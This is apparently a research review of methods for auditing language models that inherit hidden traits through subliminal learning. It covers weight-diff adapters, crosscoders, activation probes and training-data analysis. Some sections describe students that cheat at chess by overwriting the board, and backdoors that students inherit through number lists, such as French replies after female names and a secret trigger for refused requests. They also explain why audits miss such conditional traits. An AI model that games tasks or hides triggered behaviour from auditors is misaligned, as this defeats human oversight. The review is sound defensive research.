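The weight lens can only rank words or phrases from a list that the auditor supplies. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own weight changes in ordinary English. They first fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each with a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained one LoRA adapter, an addition to the weights that they could attach to any version. With the adapter attached, a version had to name its topic when asked, "What topic were you trained on?"

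They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the versions and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not in the training data. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers with the adapter averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. Answers to the same question without the adapter averaged 1.21 and 1.12. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who knew the secret code and used it in twenty questions.

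The adapter trained on favourite topics did poorly on Qwen models that had learned a news story instead, averaging only 1.25. The method also failed when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code that triggers a hidden behaviour. That adapter was wrong for all 100 test versions of each of five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by producing some of it, but can find the trigger only by working backwards from the behaviour to the input.

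The main risk of false alarms comes from the adapter's training set, in which every fine-tuned version had a hidden topic. The adapter never learned to answer that there was none, so it would presumably name a topic for a control student too. The versions also learned from text openly about their topics. To adapt the method to subliminal learning, researchers could add students trained on number lists to the training set, including many controls labelled as having no trait.

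### When the student acquires a different trait

Any sensible auditor would accept a near miss such as "kitten" for a cat student. Scoring a detector is harder when the student has acquired a trait related to, but different from, its teacher's.

Zhao and Zhong measured how often this happens. They gave each teacher one of 30 favourite cities, animals or colours, trained a student for each teacher, and measured how much training raised the log-probability of each of the 30 answers. They repeated this under 30 conditions, covering five models and several kinds of training data, with 900 students in all. In 678 of them (75 per cent), some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. The teacher's trait came first in the other 25 per cent, compared with 3 per cent expected by chance.

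Traits related to the teacher's seem to transfer. After adjusting for differences between students and between answers, answers from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as another shade of red, gained more on average than unrelated ones in all 30 conditions. In 508 of the 900 cases, at least one related answer gained more than the teacher's trait. That count alone doesn't show that related traits transfer, because with groups of about five, a random ordering would put at least one related answer ahead of the teacher's trait about 80 per cent of the time.

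It is unclear what a detector should output for the student of a vermilion-loving teacher. Compared with a control student, this student's log-probability rose by 10.89 nats for "red", 6.21 for "scarlet" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". But its most probable answer was "scarlet", with 83 per cent of the probability among the 30 colours, followed by "red" with 17 per cent. A detector could justifiably output vermilion as the teacher's trait, red as the colour that gained most, or scarlet as the student's usual answer. An auditor would need the teacher's trait to trace the source of the data, but the student's own to predict its behaviour.

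Researchers who give credit for near misses also have to raise the chance rate. If any of five related colours counts as correct, a random guess among 30 colours is right one time in six instead of one in thirty.

Scoring is even harder when the teacher has two traits. Zhao and Zhong trained students of teachers that loved two colours. In 58 per cent of cases where the two colours had opposing directions in the model's activations, one colour rose above the control and the other fell below it. This happened in 22 per cent of cases where the directions were similar. The student of a teacher that loved red and cerulean gained 5.1 nats on red and lost 4.2 on cerulean. A detector that reported only red would describe this student well but miss half of the teacher's prompt.

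### Separating a trait from changes that all students share

Some changes appear in nearly every student, whatever its teacher preferred. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B assigned blue 88.5 per cent of the probability among the 30 colours. Zhao and Zhong found that after 43 training steps, blue had become less probable in the students of 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had become more probable. An auditor who compared one of these students only with the base model could easily mistake the change for an inherited preference.

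Researchers can separate a specific effect from a shared one by training a student for each of several traits and scoring every student on every trait. The result is called a confusion matrix. Here is an invented example:

| | Cat score | Dog score | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of the cat-loving teacher | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Student of the dog-loving teacher | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Student of the owl-loving teacher | 7 | 4 | 3 |

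Cat scores are high for all three students, and the first student scores higher than the others overall. Every student scores highest on cats, so an auditor who looked at them one at a time would report that all three love cats. Both the student and trait differences can be removed by subtracting the row and column averages from each cell, then adding back the average of the whole table. Each student's score for its own teacher's trait becomes +1.33, and every other score becomes −0.67. Each student therefore has an extra 2 points on its own teacher's trait, which was not apparent from the raw scores for two of the three.

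An auditor with one student has only one row of such a table, so they can't calculate the column averages. This is why Amjith and colleagues could use the activation difference to pick out the trait among thousands of words only when they compared each student with others.

The base model can partly predict how traits transfer. Zhao and Zhong measured how each teacher's prompt changed the base model's activations, added a scaled-down version of that change to the base model, and recorded how its answers shifted. Across twelve settings in Qwen2.5-7B, these shifts correlated with the centred table of real transfers at between 0.35 and 0.81. An auditor who suspects a love of vermilion could therefore predict which other colours should rise and compare the student's whole pattern with that prediction, instead of relying on the top word. No one has tested this as a detector. The prediction would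 have to come from the student's own base model, because individual transfers correlated only weakly between models (medians of 0.13 to 0.32).

### Crosscoders and features that only look new

An auditor can also look for concepts that are in the student but not in the base model. This approach builds on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break each activation into a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands. These directions are called features, and ideally each one stands for a single concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called a crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary for two models.

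For each text, a crosscoder computes one strength f_j for each feature j but gives each model its own direction for that feature. Leaving out a constant term, it approximates the activations as

h_base ≈ sum over j of f_j d_j,base

h_student ≈ sum over j of f_j d_j,student

If a feature's direction is long in the student but has zero length in the base model, fine-tuning appears to have added the feature.

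Many such features are not new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found two ways in which a standard crosscoder goes wrong. One comes from the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse, which grows with the length of each direction. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.6 times the length. With f_j fixed at 1, the crosscoder chooses the length d for the base model that minimises

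(0.3 − d)² + 0.6d

and the answer is d = 0. For the chat model, the same calculation gives 0.7. The concept now looks as if it exists only in the chat model, although the base model represents it at 30 per cent of the strength.

The other error occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and with a different combination of features in the base model. To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well the direction of each apparently new feature, suitably scaled, explained the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had marked as new failed this check. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts instead of penalising length, largely avoided both errors.

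Features that belong to only one model can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features tend to be active on many texts and to mix several concepts. An auditor could correctly identify such a feature as new and still be unable to name the trait.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model to make real differences easier to find. They tested this on simulated activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Their crosscoder found more of those 102 than a standard one did, but it generally produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. However, it is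 worthwhile only if the auditor has the capacity to check the extra false positives. In the example with 1,000 students, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent finds one more carrier, while raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent adds about 50 students to investigate.

### Delta-Crosscoder on a subliminal student

A crosscoder may overlook a subliminal trait because it spends its features on whatever explains the most activity in both models, and a small shift explains very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to favour small differences. They set aside 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and added a penalty for failing to predict the activation difference from those features alone:

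‖(h_student − h_base) − sum over j of f_j (d_j,student − d_j,base)‖²

Here the sum leaves out the shared features. The training texts also included replies from each model, which both models processed so that any difference in the models' writing would show up in the activations.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models, including a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B student from Cloud and colleagues. One of the main features for this student was most active on texts with cat words and game-like terms such as "levels" and "points". Another was active only on numbers. Steering with the recovered direction had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. On questions about favourite animals, subtracting the direction made the student answer that it had no favourite. Adding the direction to the base model made it express affection for cats, but also for dogs and elephants.

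The evidence for "animals" is therefore stronger than the evidence for "cats". A language model that tried to infer the fine-tuning's purpose from these results scored lower on the subliminal student than the Activation Difference Lens had. Two simpler crosscoders also found a usable feature in the student, so this case does not show that the new method is better at finding inherited traits. For this student, 64 per cent of the new method's dictionary was inactive, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for the simpler crosscoders.

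By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have. Kassem and colleagues got similar results without that data for a misaligned model and one with a false belief, but they did not repeat the analysis this way for the subliminal student.

They also report that their method has no "method-level false positives", compared with 40 and 60 per cent for its rivals. They count a false positive when a method fails to find any feature that causes a fine-tuned model's new behaviour. That is a miss, because the model had changed. The result means that the method found at least one such feature in all ten models. It does not measure how often the method would flag a model without a trait.

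The researchers examined the top three features the method shortlisted for each model, and in most cases only the first had a systematic effect on behaviour. An auditor who treated all three as findings would often be wrong about two of them, so steering is a necessary check.

Kassem and colleagues also ran one real test for false alarms, by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each feature's length in one copy as a share of its total length in both, so 0.5 means no difference. Every feature that was free to differ fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none stood out. But this is the easiest possible test, because identical models have identical activations. A control student's activations differ from its base model's on almost every text, so a crosscoder would have real changes to represent, and some features would probably stand out, perhaps including the feature for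 numbers found in the cat student. Running the method on several dozen control students would show how often a feature for cats, or for something more worrying, turns up when the teacher had no trait to pass on.

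## When is the trait present but missed?

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the method would have detected a trait that was there. Some student models express an inherited trait only in contexts that resemble their training, so an auditor who runs a probe on other text may find activations much like the base model's. Most published tests used LoRA, so it is also unclear how well the methods work on students trained by full fine-tuning.

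### A preference tied to the system prompt

Todd Nief and colleagues studied context dependence in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on number lists from animal-loving teachers and varied the system prompt before each list, using prompts that didn't mention animals. Some students saw Qwen's default prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Others saw the same text with ChatGPT and OpenAI in place of Qwen and Alibaba Cloud, and a third group saw an empty prompt.

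The researchers then asked the students for their favourite animal under all three prompts. The table shows what percentage of answers contained "wolf" when students of the wolf-loving teacher were trained with rank-32 LoRA. The baseline without LoRA was 8.9 per cent.

| System prompt in training | Asked with the Qwen prompt | Asked with an empty prompt | Asked with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
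| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt still scored above the baseline under the other two prompts, but students trained with different prompts scored about the same there (13.0 and 18.8 per cent). The excess may therefore come from the prompts themselves, in which case the preference had almost vanished. The risk of missing the preference is even clearer for the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt. An auditor who tested it with Qwen's default prompt, the obvious choice, would have got fewer wolf answers than from the original model.

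Students that acquired a preference for other animals followed the same pattern. Eagle students trained at rank 128 named eagles in 71.9 per cent of answers with the Qwen prompt and 7.9 per cent with an empty one. The Qwen text can also elicit the preference from a different position. When Nief and colleagues moved it from the system prompt to the start of the user's message, the preference of owl students trained at rank 64 rose from 21.4 to 52.4 per cent.

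The training prompt also affects whether the student acquires the preference at all. When the prompt named Claude instead of Qwen, wolf students reached 75.8 per cent at the best rank, while cat students never got above 2.6 per cent.

### How one word can switch the trait on

Researchers can switch LoRA's addition to the weights on at some tokens and off at others while the model runs. When Nief and colleagues switched it on only at the token "Qwen" in the system prompt, students that had inherited a preference for cats or eagles kept most of it. When they switched it on everywhere else instead, very little of the preference remained. Most of the effect came from the MLPs in the first half of the layers.

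One experiment tested whether the signal itself depends on the word "Qwen" by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. It copied the outputs of a student's early MLPs, taken from a run with the Qwen prompt, into the original model running with the ChatGPT prompt. The original model then expressed the student's preference. Patching worked at many token positions, so the word "Qwen" triggers the signal, but the signal can take effect at other tokens. Patching failed at the last token before the reply, which suggests that attention has to carry the signal forward from an earlier token.

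Students trained with an empty system prompt have no "Qwen" token to rely on. In the owl and wolf students that still acquired a preference without it, the LoRA changes took effect at the chat template tokens, which separate the turns of a conversation. When the researchers trained and tested students without a chat template, the preference disappeared.

The simplified weight change from the earlier explanation of the weight lens shows how this can happen. It adds (a · x) b to the residual stream on an input x. Suppose b has length one and points exactly towards wolves, and a · x is 3 at the token "Qwen" but 0.1 at other tokens. The student's activations then move 3 units towards wolves at its own name and 0.1 units elsewhere, so an auditor who probes text without the name measures a thirtieth of the shift at the name.

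Real LoRA changes are more complicated, but Nief and colleagues found that the largest single component of each change recovered most of the effect at ranks below 64. The weight lens has an advantage here because it needs no test prompts, so it can't miss a change just because the prompts lack the trigger.

### Which inputs and tokens to probe

The best inputs for a probe match the format of the student's training data, including the system prompt and chat markers. An auditor who doesn't know the format can try the model's default prompt, an empty prompt and the prompts used in deployment, but should keep the results for each prompt separate. If a student shifts by 2 units under one of ten prompts and doesn't shift under the other nine, the average is only 0.2, which may be no more than the drift in a control student.

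A probe can miss a trait if it reads activations too early in the text. These models process text from left to right, so a signal triggered by the word "Qwen" can't appear before that word, and it reaches later tokens only if attention carries it there. Blank and colleagues had favourable conditions for finding a trait direction because they read activations after the whole prompt and used requests from the student's own training data.

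A probe at the last token may still work, even though the patch there failed. The patch copied only the outputs of early MLPs at that position. In an ordinary run, attention can bring the signal to the last token from earlier ones, and a probe on a later layer could detect it.

A shift found on many different questions may still disappear when the system prompt changes. Morgulis and Hewitt found such a shift in students of steered teachers, but they varied the user's request, not the system prompt. If every request comes with the same system prompt or chat markers, those shared tokens could produce the shift each time.

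### Why web text still revealed a love of cats

The Activation Difference Lens seems to contradict this, because it found a student's love of cats in the first five tokens of ordinary web text. No system prompt comes before those tokens, so the word "Qwen" could not have triggered the trait.

The two results are compatible if the student shifts slightly on all text and much more after the right prompt. Nief and colleagues counted answers, and a small shift may not change which animal the student names. The lens averages the shift over many texts and then amplifies it. In the wolf example, a shift of 0.1 units would rarely change an answer, but it points in the same direction as the shift of 3 units and would look the same after amplification.

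The steering step may also have helped, because the student was answering chat requests. If those requests included Qwen's default prompt, the prompt could have activated the trait and strengthened the cat content. Comparing the student's activation differences on the same texts with and without the default prompt would show how much of the shift depends on the prompt. Until someone does this for a range of students, one success with web text is weak evidence that web text is enough to detect a trait.

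Probing a model on ordinary text is even less reliable when its training data also included ordinary text. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in such text removed most of the readable trace from models trained on false facts, though they did not test this on subliminal students. In some cases, the mixing also made it harder for the model to learn what it was meant to learn. A weaker trace then partly reflects weaker learning. It is misleading only if the trace fades while the belief or preference stays.

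A subliminal student could plausibly end up in that position. Suppose half of its training data is number lists from a cat-loving teacher, in chat format, and the other half is web text from elsewhere. Shifting towards cats helps the student predict the lists but not the web text, so training would favour a shift that occurs only in chat format. The student could then still prefer cats when users ask it questions in chat, but show almost no shift on web text.

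### Does the trait survive full fine-tuning?

Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning works without LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the LoRA rank increases. The cat preference peaked at 39.0 per cent at rank 8 and fell to 1.2 per cent by rank 256, while the eagle preference peaked at rank 128. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. They suggest that a student can match its teacher's numbers either by learning their distribution directly or by picking up the preference entangled with it, and that it picks up the preference only at some ranks.

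Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Fully fine-tuned students could still learn the steering vector from steered teachers' data, but more weakly and less consistently than students trained with LoRA. Blank and colleagues think full fine-tuning fails to pass on preferences because the resulting shift in the student is too small to affect its behaviour.

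Morgulis and Hewitt found that full fine-tuning passed on the traits of steered teachers. They also cite Lawrence Feng, who found subliminal learning at every LoRA rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data for each one. With suitable settings, Feng also found it under full fine-tuning.

The positive results are stronger evidence here, because a failure may only mean that the settings were wrong. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a rate that works well for LoRA can work poorly for full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴. Morgulis and Hewitt used a tenth of that for full fine-tuning. So the fall at high ranks may be due as much to the training settings as to LoRA itself.

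There is a similar dispute over whether traits transfer under plain SGD. Nief and colleagues got about as much transfer with SGD as with their usual optimizer, and Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer after raising the learning rate to between 0.3 and 1. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's successful SGD result, even when they tried that group's settings.

An auditor needs to know both whether the trait transfers and whether it leaves a trace that internal methods can detect. Few researchers have tested the latter in models fine-tuned without LoRA.

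| Study | Teachers | Student's training | Did the trait transfer? | Was there a trace in the activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | LoRA | Yes, at some ranks | Patching transferred the preference, but they tested no detector |
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | Full | No | Not tested |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted and steered | Full | No, for prompted teachers | Yes for steered teachers, but weaker than with LoRA |
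| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | LoRA | Yes | Yes |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | Full | Yes | Not tested |

The largest gap is in the last row, where the students have a trait but no one has checked whether it can be detected in their activations. Feng's finding, as Morgulis and Hewitt describe it, is also about whether students acquire the trait, not whether an auditor could detect it. A company that trains all of a model's weights therefore can't rely on detection rates measured on LoRA students, including the weight lens's rates.

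### Abilities that one direction does not capture

Probes and steering vectors rely on a single direction to represent most of what the student learned. This works fairly well for a favourite animal but less well for more complicated traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students can inherit abilities from unrelated data. The researchers trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no model could have seen before. The teacher then continued word lists and answered general instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words from its responses.

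The student learned part of the task. Its predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher. The researchers then looked for a single steering vector that would give the original model the same ability. The best vector explained 39 per cent of the variation on whole-number inputs like those the teacher had learned from. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, it explained only 11 per cent, while the student explained 29 per cent.

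There was a similar gap in letter counting. The best vector raised the original model's accuracy from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent, and the best student reached 59.8 per cent. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training data, the original model with the vector was never right, while the student was right 11.1 per cent of the time.

One vector at one layer could therefore reproduce only part of what the students had learned. This doesn't show that activation diffing would miss these abilities, because the researchers optimised the vectors on examples of the tasks instead of taking them from the students. But an auditor who removed one suspicious direction and saw the ability weaken could easily underestimate how much of it remained.

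### Audits that missed a conditional behaviour

Conditional behaviours are harder to find than preferences because the auditor has to supply the right condition. Madl's scan of output words identified a student's preferred word but not its sycophancy. Madl traced this to the two traits depending on different parts of the model.

The preference depends on the output layer, where words with related meanings have similar vectors. Even when Madl removed the preferred word from the training signal, a student that learned to favour words with similar vectors came to favour the preferred word too. In one test, the student's probability for the word fell from 0.49 to 0.03 when Madl also removed the 100 words with the closest vectors. Removing words that express agreement in the same way barely affected sycophancy, which fell from 63 to 59 per cent of the teacher's effect.

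Madl then swapped layers between the student and the original model. The student's inner layers with the original output layer kept all of the sycophancy, while the reverse combination showed essentially none. So the behaviour comes from computations in the inner layers, and no single output word reveals it.

A screen that Madl ran before training also failed. It measures what Madl calls coverage:

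coverage = cos(d₀, Δθ_T)

Here d₀ is the direction of the student's first training step and Δθ_T is the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. The theorem from Cloud and colleagues implies that this cosine should not be negative. In a small image classifier, coverage predicted how much students would inherit, with a rank correlation of 0.95. For sycophancy, coverage stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 across different kinds of training data and did not predict transfer. One reason is that most of the inherited behaviour lies outside the teacher's direction. When Madl removed the student's movement along that direction, 80 to 88 per cent of the transferred behaviour remained.

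In another audit, Madl tried to expose sycophancy by comparing students trained at high and low numerical precision. Storing the weights with fewer digits during training had greatly weakened word preferences, but the sycophancy did not weaken as predicted. The student did differ from four control students, but only on a measure of agreement with false claims, which an auditor would use only after suspecting sycophancy.

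Madl also tested a harmless stand-in for a backdoor. The teacher refused requests marked "RESTRICTED" unless a secret trigger was present, and complied with all others. Madl scored each model by how much the trigger increased compliance with restricted requests, minus its effect on allowed ones. The teacher scored 2.0 and the students scored 1.90 to 1.99, so the students had inherited nearly the whole rule. A scan on neutral prompts found that words of compliance had become more probable, which showed that the student was unusual but did not reveal the rule.

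Madl looked for the backdoor more actively by optimising an artificial prompt to make the student comply without the trigger, expecting a student with a hidden habit of complying to be easier to push into it. Early in the search on Gemma 3 1B, however, the backdoored student's compliance score was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.78 for clean students. In a small Qwen model, the backdoored student was within the normal range. An auditor who treated resistance to this test as a sign of safety would have rated the backdoored Gemma student safer than the clean ones.

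Madl did not test probes on the students' activations. Probes might do better, since they read the inner layers where these behaviours arise, but a probe for sycophancy would probably need true and false claims as inputs. The students' training prompts also contained the claims and triggers, so we can't infer from these failures how the audits would perform on students trained only on numbers.

### Backdoors inherited from numbers

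A student can inherit a backdoor without seeing its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise, then trained students to match the teacher's probabilities on number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with the female names from the teacher's training, and on 20.2 per cent of prompts with other female names. They never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name.

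This is surprising because nothing in the lists triggers the rule. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) explains that ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass to a student through generated text because typical triggers appear too rarely in it, and argues that a rule with a rare trigger should leave the teacher's output unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. The French backdoor shows that such a rule can still leave a faint trace. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on sampled numbers instead of full probabilities, the student needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French after a female name.

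An auditor who doesn't suspect names could easily miss such a backdoor. Suppose one test prompt in a hundred contains a female name. The student would answer in French on about 0.24 per cent of prompts, and the auditor would need nearly 1,300 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a French answer at least once. If the student's activations shift only when a name appears, averaging over all the prompts makes the shift a hundred times smaller. A secret password would be even harder to find than a trigger as common as female names, because an auditor would almost never come across it by chance.

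Some inherited misbehaviour appears only when the model can act. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board position, and trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for control students. Questions about favourite animals or general knowledge would give them no opportunity to cheat.

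A rare behaviour can come from an activation shift that is present on every text. In the experiment with sampled numbers, the teacher got its French backdoor from a steering vector instead of fine-tuning. If one fixed vector can cause French answers only after female names, a student that copies the vector might have the same shift on every text. Activation diffing could then detect the shift on web text, although the auditor might not know what it does. If the student produces the shift only after a female name, as the wolf student did after "Qwen", activation diffing on web text without such names would miss it. Dubiński and colleagues report no activation probes on their students. Measuring the students' activation differences on matched prompts with female names, male names and no names would show which of these happens.

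## Can the trait be read from the training data before a student is trained?

An auditor could in principle use the training data to detect a trait before any student is trained on it. Reading the number lists as text reveals almost nothing, so the more promising methods run the base model on the data and measure which numbers it predicts badly. Some of these methods have described a trait in words without any hint of what it was. Which method works seems to depend on whether the teacher was given the trait by a prompt or by a steering vector, and an auditor usually wouldn't know which was used.

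### Numbers tied to animals

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes token entanglement as one explanation of the signal. A language model compares its final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. There are tens of thousands of these vectors, but they have only a few thousand dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. When the activation moves towards the vector for "owl", it also moves slightly closer to the vectors for some unrelated tokens, such as "087" in the paper's example.

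On this account, a teacher that loves owls writes 087 slightly more often than usual. When a student learns to do the same, its activation moves towards the vector for 087, and therefore also towards "owl".

Zur and colleagues tested the link between numbers and animals without any training. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved a certain number and then asked for its favourite animal. When the number was 23, the share of "cat" answers rose from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. Of the 18 animals, prompting worked for 12 and subliminal learning had worked for 7, and the two methods had several successes and failures in common.

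They also counted entangled numbers in the lists that Qwen had written for Cloud and colleagues. For most animals, the numbers entangled with that animal were more common in its lists than in the others, often clearly enough to match a dataset to its animal. The method failed for elephants, where subliminal learning was also weak. An auditor could use such counts, but only with a list of candidate animals and comparable datasets from other teachers.

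Entanglement can't be the whole explanation. When Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5 per cent, which should remove most entangled numbers, the owl preference fell from 60 to about 28 per cent but did not disappear. The order of the numbers also matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers within each list destroys the signal, even though every number's frequency stays the same.

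The link between animals and numbers is also weak on average. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested whether the numbers that become more probable when a model is prompted to love an animal also make that animal more probable when the model is prompted to love them. Over 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the correlation between the two effects was 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in the 70B version. It was about −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits. A few pairs could still be strongly linked, and Velmurugan did not train any students.

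### The few positions where teachers differ

Simon Schrodi and colleagues rejected entanglement as a necessary cause in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). As Morgulis and Hewitt summarise their argument, the signal comes from divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different traits would choose different continuations. At most positions, the preceding text largely determines what comes next, so every teacher writes the same thing. Where several continuations are about equally likely, a small influence from the teacher's prompt can determine which one it writes.

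A real list shows where such positions might be. Hadley and Gultepe asked a Gemma 2B teacher with an owl prompt to continue 817, 53, 29, 751, 372. It replied with "817, 53, 29, 751, 372, 43, 19, 582, 291, 857". The first five numbers are copied from the request, so they reveal almost nothing about the teacher. The teacher had more freedom in choosing the other five. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each number counts as one token.

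| Number | Probability with the owl prompt | Probability without it | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 19 | 1.5% | 1.6% | −0.06 |
| 582 | 0.9% | 0.6% | +0.41 |
| 291 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 857 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0 |

The logs add up to about 0.34, so the owl prompt makes this list 1.4 times as probable, and all of the increase comes from one number, 582. If a cat-loving teacher would have produced a different number in that position, 582 is a divergence token. But 582 has no apparent connection to owls, and in a different list it might be equally probable for every teacher.

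Schrodi and colleagues also found that a trait can transfer when the teacher always writes its most probable token instead of sampling at random. Zur and colleagues had suggested that random sampling matters because, over 30,000 numbers, it reveals small shifts in the teacher's probabilities. Without random sampling, a shift is visible only where it changes which token is most probable. Those tokens are divergence tokens, so the result fits Schrodi and colleagues' account.

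### What the base model's activations show

Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in the base model's average activations when it read a steered teacher's lists. They averaged the activations over 512 such lists and subtracted the average over 512 lists from the unbiased model. The output tokens closest to the difference were not animal words, and adding the difference to the model did not produce a coherent preference.

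Activations on lists written by animal-loving teachers can still differ from those on control lists. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, a blog post on work in progress, reports that a probe on a fairly early layer of Gemma 2 9B distinguished the two kinds of list with 88.5 per cent accuracy. When the probe had to choose between five animals and the control, its accuracy was 34.5 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing, and most of its success came from recognising the control lists.

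The probe may have detected fine-tuning in general, because the teachers had learned their preferences through fine-tuning while the control lists came from the original model. Fine-tuning also lowered one teacher's score on a test of general knowledge by more than ten points. A teacher fine-tuned on something neutral would be a fairer control. The same post also used the average difference for the dog lists as a steering vector. At high strength the vector made the model favour dogs, yet at one layer its cosine similarity with the activation for the word "dog" was −0.71. Interpreting the vector by its similarity to known words would have badly misled an auditor.

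### Why a gradient can reveal more

An activation reflects what the model computes while reading a list. A gradient also depends on how the model's predictions differ from what the teacher wrote, and the teacher's trait has its effect through that difference.

Suppose the base model gives 582 a probability of 2 per cent in some position and the owl teacher gives it 3 per cent. In 10,000 such positions, 582 appears about 300 times instead of 200. The average activation changes slightly because the model reads 582 more often, but reading 582 doesn't activate its concept of owls. The gradient instead shows how the activation would have to change for the model to write 582 more often, and in a steered teacher the owl vector caused that change.

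The calculation is simplest at the last layer, where the model computes the probability p_v of each token v by comparing its activation with the token's vector u_v. If the teacher's probabilities are q_v, the average direction that reduces the base model's error is

−g = sum over v of (q_v − p_v) u_v

If the base model had written the lists itself, q would equal p and the sum would be zero. Everything that the teacher and the base model have in common cancels out. Now suppose the teacher is the base model with a small vector s added to this activation. To a first approximation,

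−g · s = variance of (u_v · s) under the base model's probabilities ≥ 0

so the direction leans towards the steering vector and never away from it. It needn't point exactly along s, because changes that strongly affect the predictions count for more. Hadley and Gultepe steered at earlier layers and with a large vector, so for them this calculation is only a guide.

The match between gradients and steering vectors, which was clearer in Gemma than in Llama, broadly agrees with it. Using the gradient as a steering vector moderately increased the preference for the animal in Gemma but had no coherent effect in Llama. The gradient was not clear enough in either model for the closest words to name the animal.

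The gradients' failure with prompted teachers is harder to attribute to the choice of trait direction than the similar failure with trained students. Adding the gradient to the model and reading off the words closest to it both failed, and neither test uses a trait direction.

### Training one vector on the data

A gradient gives only the first step towards a better prediction. Morgulis and Hewitt continued the optimization with a method they call vector recovery. They froze the base model, added one adjustable vector to its residual stream at every token, and trained that vector to make 10,000 lists more probable. They also trained its strength and the range of layers where it was added.

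To describe the recovered vector in words, they added it to the model while it answered 20 short, neutral questions such as "Who are you?" They repeated this at strengths from 0 to 10, because a weak vector has no visible effect and a strong one produces gibberish. GPT-4o then read all the answers and guessed what the vector represented, without being told the trait.

Vector recovery worked for steered teachers in four model families, and the recovered vectors had high cosine similarity with the originals. It also worked for whole statements, though less well than for animals. A vector recovered from the lists of a teacher steered towards "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple" made the model repeat that exact sentence. Students trained on the same kind of data rarely produce such statements, so vector recovery can reveal a trait that questioning the student would probably miss.

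The words can still be partly wrong. Morgulis and Hewitt's sample answer for the statement "I hate immigrants" expresses hatred of Chinese people. An auditor reading that answer would correctly report hostility towards a group but could name the wrong group.

Hadley and Gultepe got a matching result with a simpler version that trains a vector at one fixed layer. On lists from steered teachers, the vector produced a stronger preference than training a full LoRA student did. The tokens closest to the owl vector included "owl" and "nest". On lists from prompted teachers, where both teams' attempts failed, the closest tokens were unrelated words such as "Jewel" and "Basil".

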